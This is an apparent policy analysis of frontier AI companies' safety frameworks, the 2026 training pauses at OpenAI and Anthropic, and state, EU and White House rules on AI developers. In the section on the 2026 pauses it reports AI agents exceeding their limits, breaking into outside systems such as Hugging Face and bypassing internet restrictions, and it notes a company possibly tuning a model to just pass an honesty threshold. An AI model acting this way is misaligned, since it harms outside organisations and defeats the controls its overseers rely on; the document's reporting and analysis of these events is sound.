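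The commitments Anthropic kept differ from those it dropped mainly in cost. The protections against biological misuse include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version required about 24% more computing power and led the model to refuse 0.4% more of users' requests. The company knew this cost and was already paying it. The cost of a pause can't be known in advance, because the pause lasts until the safeguards are ready.

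### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

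These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the internal safety group's advice or decide without it. A board committee only oversees such decisions. Coggins and colleagues also complain that the framework doesn't strictly demand any evaluation. That is true of any document a company can rewrite, so the chief executive's power to overrule the safety group is the more useful finding.

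Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month was less explicit about depending on competitors. Its highest risk threshold covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that gave no more help than a rival's might not cross it.

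Such clauses make some sense for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one unguarded model. They make much less sense for accidents, or for a system that escapes its developer's control, because each careless developer adds a separate risk.

Standards can also slip when every company measures its risk against the rest of the market. If each developer promises to release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases can raise the total risk to 2.6 times its original level without anyone breaking that promise. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn of this kind of collective weakening.

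The clauses differ in what happens when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival releases something dangerous without them. Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It will rarely have that confidence, since most safety work isn't visible to outsiders, so the weaker terms will usually apply. OpenAI's default is better, but one careless company is enough to trigger its exception. If each of eight rivals has an independent 10% chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one is 57%.

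In Han and colleagues' model of safety pledges, conditional promises worked because a developer that refused to sign lost the benefit of the other's restraint. The companies' clauses do little to create that incentive. None specifies exactly what a rival must do to keep the others careful, and a company that is behind may welcome the leaders dropping costly safeguards.

### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

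Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group accuses three companies of breaking their own rules:

- **xAI** said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code.
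- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, its framework then required safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability.
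- **Google** released an update of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in the same month. The update scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch.

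The case against xAI is the strongest, since the rule set a numerical limit and the model was well above it. Gallagher rejects the company's excuse, arguing that coding agents are more dangerous than chatbots because they act on their own more. The case against OpenAI depends on how one reads a sentence. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both thought the sentence was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the release. Google may have run the tests and only failed to publish the results.

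Unfortunately, these cases give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. xAI's breach was easy to prove because xAI had named a test and a limit. Its next model to attract attention, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That may reflect real work on honesty, but it also suggests that a company may aim for the number itself.

Anthropic has reported smaller lapses. In October 2024 it said it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others, which could make a model look less capable than it was. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it also judged their seriousness itself and changed the rule afterwards.

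California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document for this purpose instead of submitting its scaling policy. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic over this document, although the company did not break it. Anthropic says its scaling policy should stay focused on the most serious risks and not grow to cover every legal duty. But the arrangement also means that the company's most detailed promises are not legally enforceable.

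### The pauses of August and September 2026

Half a year after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. Between April and September 2026, AI agents in tests or training at the two companies repeatedly went beyond their intended limits, and some broke into the systems of outside organisations such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, would reach the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The two-week halt affected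 the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had for several weeks paused the training exercises it considered riskier.

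OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

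These decisions are evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety concerns. OpenAI held back a finished flagship model despite competitive pressure, and no law required it to. But the delay was fairly short. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, so the September pause had either ended by then or never covered all the work on that model. The public also knows about the pauses mainly from the companies, which decided what to stop and when to start again.

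The two companies' troubles also came at the same time, which made it easier to stop, because a developer that pauses for two weeks while its closest rival is dealing with a similar problem loses less ground than one that pauses alone. This competitive equivalence was accidental, and neither company can count on it next time.

### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI's pledges partly explain its pause on 7 August. Its framework requires safeguards for a model at the highest risk level during development, not only after release, and the pause fits that rule closely. But Anthropic paused even though it no longer promised to, so a pledge can't have been necessary. The frameworks may still have helped at both companies by giving them staff, tests and procedures that could find a problem and stop the work.

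The incidents explain the timing much better. The halts followed within weeks of the incidents or their discovery, and they mostly covered the activities that had gone wrong, which were hacking tests and the training of agents that use tools. But in 2025, three developers strengthened their protections against biological weapons without a misuse incident prompting them, and the people protected were mostly not customers. That is probably the best evidence that frameworks can change conduct, though filters cost far less than a long pause.

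Customer demand is also a plausible reason, especially for the shelved release. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and databases needs the agent to stay within its instructions, so a model that does not is a faulty product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra even if it did not care about safety. But customer demand may not lead a company to fix a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, because that model may still work well for everyone who pays for it.

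This is the main limit of an argument associated with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

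Meta's delay and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him. Companies do hold back products when a failure would embarrass them or drive customers away. But these incentives existed before the summer and did not prevent the incidents. A company that becomes careful after an accident can avoid the next one, but that helps little if the first is a catastrophe.

The effect of expected regulation is harder to assess. The incidents drew the attention of Congress, and a company under investigation has good reason to look responsible. But a strict federal law was not a very credible threat in August, because President Trump opposed binding rules. Such a law has become more likely since the November elections, which gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calculates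 that a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to pass, and 67 there and 290 in the House to overcome a veto. He thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, have a better chance.

Fear of regulation may better explain why the companies announced their pauses than why they paused. A developer can stop a training run without telling anyone, but it gains credit with legislators only if they hear about it. The same may be true of OpenAI's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Mowshowitz cautiously describes in *AI #197* as "at least some form of" embedding. If these evaluators can speak freely, they could at least make the next pause easier to check.

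These reasons probably worked together, and the evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributed. It would help to see how a company behaves when its tests reveal a serious danger to people outside the company, no accident has happened yet, and its closest rival is about to release a similar model. Neither the filters of 2025 nor the pauses of 2026 showed this, because the filters placed little burden on the companies and the pauses followed accidents.

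### Companies that published little or nothing

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by June 2026. The institute also urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had both promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris.

Mistral objected to the index when Axios asked for comment. It releases its models for anyone to download and modify, and it argued that the businesses using them can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. The concern about concentrated power is fair, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks a framework. Meta published one while it was also releasing its main models for download. Testing before release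 matters even more for such models because the developer can't recall them or add a filter later.

The Chinese companies' silence is harder to interpret, because they operate under binding national rules and tend to leave safety policy to the government. The graders called this "complete passivity" towards the most serious risks. But a company can take precautions without publishing a framework. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and has procedures for responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its Chinese peers about signs that its models might act against their users' wishes.

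xAI did publish a framework, but late. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. In 2026 xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

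Some evidence suggests that companies learn from one another's frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Meta's and Anthropic's to justify some of its principles. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) still counted Meta among the stragglers in December, but Meta has since added detail on how it identifies risks. However, these companies had already decided to have a framework. They also copied weaker terms, since four leading developers have now softened their pledges to pause.

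Companies seem to have written frameworks more because of deadlines than because of their rivals' example. Many published theirs around the Paris summit, the deadline governments had persuaded them to accept. Fuller versions appeared in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and even xAI updated its framework then. DeepSeek, which had signed nothing at Seoul, could have copied its rivals' frameworks for more than two years but published none. If DeepSeek or another laggard releases a sufficiently dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax the safeguards on its own models.

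## Laws and government agreements that build on company frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union enforces its AI Act partly through a code that companies helped to shape. In September 2026, the White House obtained promises from six companies that were not backed by law. In every case the companies write the framework or design the controls, so much depends on who outside the companies can judge them.

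### California's SB 53

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. The state bills that followed dropped the shutdown requirement, and legislators turned instead to what the leading developers were already doing. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature calls published frameworks an industry best practice but adds that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

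The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

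Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts test each new model for biological risks, then skips the test to release a model sooner. Before 2026, it risked only bad publicity. Now the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. The developer must also publish a report with each release that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. If it claims in that report that the test took place, it commits another violation. An employee who works on these risks can report the company to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

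California has no inspectors for this purpose. Developers must report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Neither kind of report is public.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Amendments limited certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore not have had to report the break-ins by their AI agents in 2026. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test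 designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether an agent that gets past internet restrictions has deceived anyone.

It is too early to judge the law by its enforcement. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and they will be anonymous. New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone yet because their laws have not taken effect.

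### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to write the vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues criticised, because a company can break only the promises it has made. For example, one developer might promise eight weeks of outside testing for every model, while its rival promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after two weeks of tests, the first developer could owe $1 million and its rival probably owes nothing, even if the two models are equally dangerous.

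The fine is small. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that can owe it. For a company with $20 billion a year, it is less than half an hour's revenue. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million. Breaking several promises at once would raise the total, but a developer will rarely delay a valuable model to avoid a fine of this size. Companies probably have more to fear from a public lawsuit, in which the state could demand internal documents. That fear also encourages them to make vague promises. Anthropic's decision to write a thinner, separate framework for California is consistent with this, though the company gives another reason.

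SB 53 partly counters the incentive by requiring a framework to cover ten topics, including outside testing, protection of model weights and the developer's own use of its models, so a developer cannot leave out the difficult ones. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and a weak approach fits that wording. The developer also defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

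Second, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly abandon a promise. However, the wording does not clearly prevent a developer from loosening a threshold on 1 March, releasing a model on 2 March and publishing the change at the end of the month. The report published with the model would give outsiders some warning, because it must summarise the risk assessment.

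The third provision lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad kind of model that the law covers. A developer therefore cannot exclude a danger from the legal definition just because a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer. This is stricter than the companies' habit of measuring their risk against the rest of the market. But a developer can still add a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival does, and following that clause counts as complying with the framework.

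SB 53 sets no minimum level of testing or protection, though a minimum would have been the most direct answer to the problem. The legislators wanted transparency first and accepted that safety would still depend on developers taking due care.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and later signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and covers the same ten topics, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, which makes a one-line answer harder to defend. Developers must also report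 critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The larger difference from California is a permanent office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring further reports. Large developers pay its costs. No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the office. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement is weaker than licensing. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The RAISE Act does not give the office a bank examiner's power to enter a company and read its internal test results.

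New York has also set up its own testing programme. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will take part through a centre at Binghamton University, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. The scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they cannot check a model before its release. But if they found that a released model fails a test its developer claims it passed, the attorney general would have evidence of a false statement.

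Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual external audit. California and New York have no comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring audits had been politically difficult. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators to California's bill in July 2025 but later removed it, and that a similar duty was removed from New York's bill after fierce opposition.

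The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how an audit works:

- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety and must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.
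- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who reads internal records could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, which outsiders can rarely do from published documents. But the auditor checks the company against the law and the company's own framework, so a company with modest promises can pass, as with the chemical industry's certificates. A developer that dislikes a critical report can also hire a different auditor the next year, since the ban on payment by results does not prevent that.

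The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against. Their support fits the example of the ten developers, in which companies that already take precautions gain from a law that makes the others take them too. It may also show that the duties add little burden for companies that already have a framework and outside evaluators. They may also have wanted a model for federal law that they could accept, and the vote doesn't show which of these motives they had.

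### The European Union's code

The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI developers and offers a voluntary code as one way to meet them. CSIS lists four duties for developers of the most capable models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act describes these only broadly, while the Code of Practice sets out how a developer can show that it meets them. Independent experts drafted the code in 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners.

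The European Commission's first list of the code's signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The main difference between this code and an ordinary pledge is that refusing did not exempt Meta from any of its obligations. Meta only lost a convenient way to prove compliance.

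Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework with its own risk tiers and explains why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. It must give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but has to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce risk. Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute urged to publish a full framework, may therefore have one that the public cannot see. The code also requires outside evaluation, but according to CSIS, a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

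The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or have experts test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's fine for one violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

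These powers reduce the incentive to promise less. A European developer with a vague framework still has to meet the underlying duty, and the AI Office can object that the framework's thresholds are too lax. But the office needs enough experts to contest a company's judgement about its own model, and it has to be willing to penalise companies whose products many Europeans want.

| Regime | Companies with the main duties | What they publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Who sets risk thresholds |
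|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework, report on each new model | Attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | The company |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | New state office, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The company |
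| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Independent auditor, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The company |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Summaries where needed | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | The company, but the AI Office can object |
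| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | No duty to publish audits | The company's own auditor and board | None | The company |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

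Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that the accord creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

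After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced some dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
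| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor in January or does not. But companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may start without a clear way to measure success. The board review is only an aim. Unless the companies choose to publish more, outsiders will learn only that a company has an auditor, not what the auditor found.

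In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised particular actions, such as having outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks and developing ways to detect AI-generated content. In the 2026 accord, they promised an organisation that is supposed to make sure such work gets done. The newer promises better address the weak governance that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks. But the accord provides less public information than the 2023 commitments, in which companies also promised to report publicly on what their models could do.

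Five of the accord's six signatories had signed the earlier commitments. The sixth is xAI, whose signature matters because the company had received a failing safety grade in July. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple signed the earlier commitments but not the accord.

The earlier pledge also shows how quickly political support for voluntary commitments can disappear. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. After Trump's election in November 2024, a reporter asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said explicitly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The others may have continued their safety work, but their silence suggests that some companies saw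 the pledge as an arrangement with one administration. That gives some reason to doubt that the 2026 accord would outlast the president who signed it.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could punish a broken promise

If a company ignores the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and Londono argues that this prohibition could cover a broken safety commitment. The FTC has used the same law against broken privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating the order that settled the case.

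The FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or do. Materiality is probably easier to show, because the agency presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to consumers. A company could try to rebut that presumption by showing that consumers don't choose a coding assistant based on its biosecurity tests.

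It is harder to show that a promise was misleading, because a company can make it sincerely and break it later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The FTC would have a good case against a signatory that has hired no auditor by January but still tells customers it follows the accord, and a weak case if the company openly says it needs more time. A board committee that never meets would be even weaker evidence, because the companies said only that they would aim for a meeting.

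Two disputes from the previous section show the same difference. xAI released a model that broke the company's published limit on dishonesty, and customers could still read that limit even though xAI was not applying it. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause. People who had relied on the pledge may feel misled, but customers who signed up afterwards could see the new terms.

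Even a successful case may cost a company little at first. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in court. The usual result is an order to stop. If the company breaks that order, as Facebook did, it can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC must also choose to bring the case. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025 and has said AI companies should police themselves.

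The deception theory is therefore sound in principle but a weak substitute for a mandate. It works best against false claims about what a company already does, and it gives companies another reason to write that they "aim" to do something rather than that they "will" do it.

SB 53 may be the more useful tool against the accord's signatories. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not any consumer relied on them. A large developer that falsely claims an auditor has approved its controls against biological misuse could owe California up to $1 million for a first offence. The law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so it would not punish a company for describing an honest plan that later failed.

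### Companies that would never volunteer

A statute can cover a company that has signed no voluntary commitment, wherever it is based. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws extend to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect covers every major frontier developer in the world. But a state would find it much harder to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no US office or assets. The EU can at least order such a company's model off its market, but neither the EU nor a US state can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

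The size thresholds exclude some of the companies that most need legal pressure. Outside estimates suggest that DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, which is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek publishes no framework, and the state laws do not require one unless its newer models used far more computing power. The AI Office can place a smaller model under the EU's strictest duties if it judges the model dangerous enough. In California, only the legislature can lower the threshold, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

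The revenue test also excludes a well-funded start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations before it sells anything. The start-up would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as the release date and intended uses, but it would not need a framework. It also would not face the fines for failing to report an incident, which apply only to large developers in all three state laws. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028.

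Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a rich parent company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. Alibaba is large enough that its cloud division would easily meet the revenue test if it offered a sufficiently large model in California. xAI is also within the law's scope. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the American threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch listed about 15 more between the European and American thresholds.

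These counts are probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic had no model among the three but has written a framework for California, which suggests that it considers itself covered. The threshold is hard to enforce against a company that stays silent, since outsiders can only estimate whether its model is large enough.

As companies build larger models, more will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could have an equally capable successor at the threshold eight months later, and below it soon after. This matters most for misuse, because one poorly guarded model is enough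 to cause harm, whatever its size.

### Federal law and the attempt to override the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means replacing them with lighter national rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so unless Congress passes a new law, the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal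 law.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development. Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules instead. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most powerful models through a federal evaluation programme before release. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

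Federal agencies have relied on agreements and existing powers. CSIS reports that the government considered requiring a review before release after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, but settled on a voluntary framework in June 2026. A federal testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Also in June 2026, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. It can evidently act against a particular model without a new statute, but it used this power to control access, not to set a testing standard for every developer.

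Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and thresholds, so a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, files its statements and pays for an annual audit will meet most of the duties in all three states. The best argument for pre-emption, that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws, is therefore a weak objection to the frontier laws so far. It would become stronger if other states chose different thresholds or if New York's new office wrote demanding rules of its own.

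The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law. A federal law that did this and overrode state laws would give California and New York the audits they lack. But if it copied only the accord, the public would lose the published frameworks, the incident reports and the ban on false statements. Illinois's SB 315 offers an alternative by letting a developer follow designated federal rules in place of the state's if those rules include equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

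## Proposals for an industry regulator, an insurance duty and an antitrust waiver

The state laws and the White House accord leave most technical judgements to the AI companies, because few people elsewhere know how to test a frontier model. Three proposals would also rely on the companies' expertise but change who controls it. The industry regulator and the insurance duty would make participation compulsory, while the antitrust waiver would only make it legally safer for willing companies to cooperate.

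| | Industry regulator set up by law | Compulsory insurance through a mutual | Antitrust waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above a size threshold | Compulsory for a few frontier developers | Voluntary |
| Funding | Members' fees | Premiums | Each company pays its own costs |
| Who writes the rules | The regulator, subject to a federal agency | The insurer, as conditions of cover | The cooperating companies |
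| Sanctions | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | Higher premiums, loss of cover | Only what the companies agree |
| Government oversight | The agency has the final say on rules and penalties | The law sets the minimum cover, and officials check the insurer's finances | Antitrust agencies watch for abuse |
| Problem it addresses | Free riders outside the programme | Damage that a developer would not have to pay for | Fear of legal trouble among willing companies |

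### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, self-regulatory organisation that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. A broker that leaves it can no longer trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. As Thomas explains, minor rule changes take effect immediately and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while a major revision often takes a few months. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

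In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar US-led body for AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would vet the most capable models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

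Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their own plans at about the same time. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three men wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards. Amodei went furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a release. The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government might soon agree on one.

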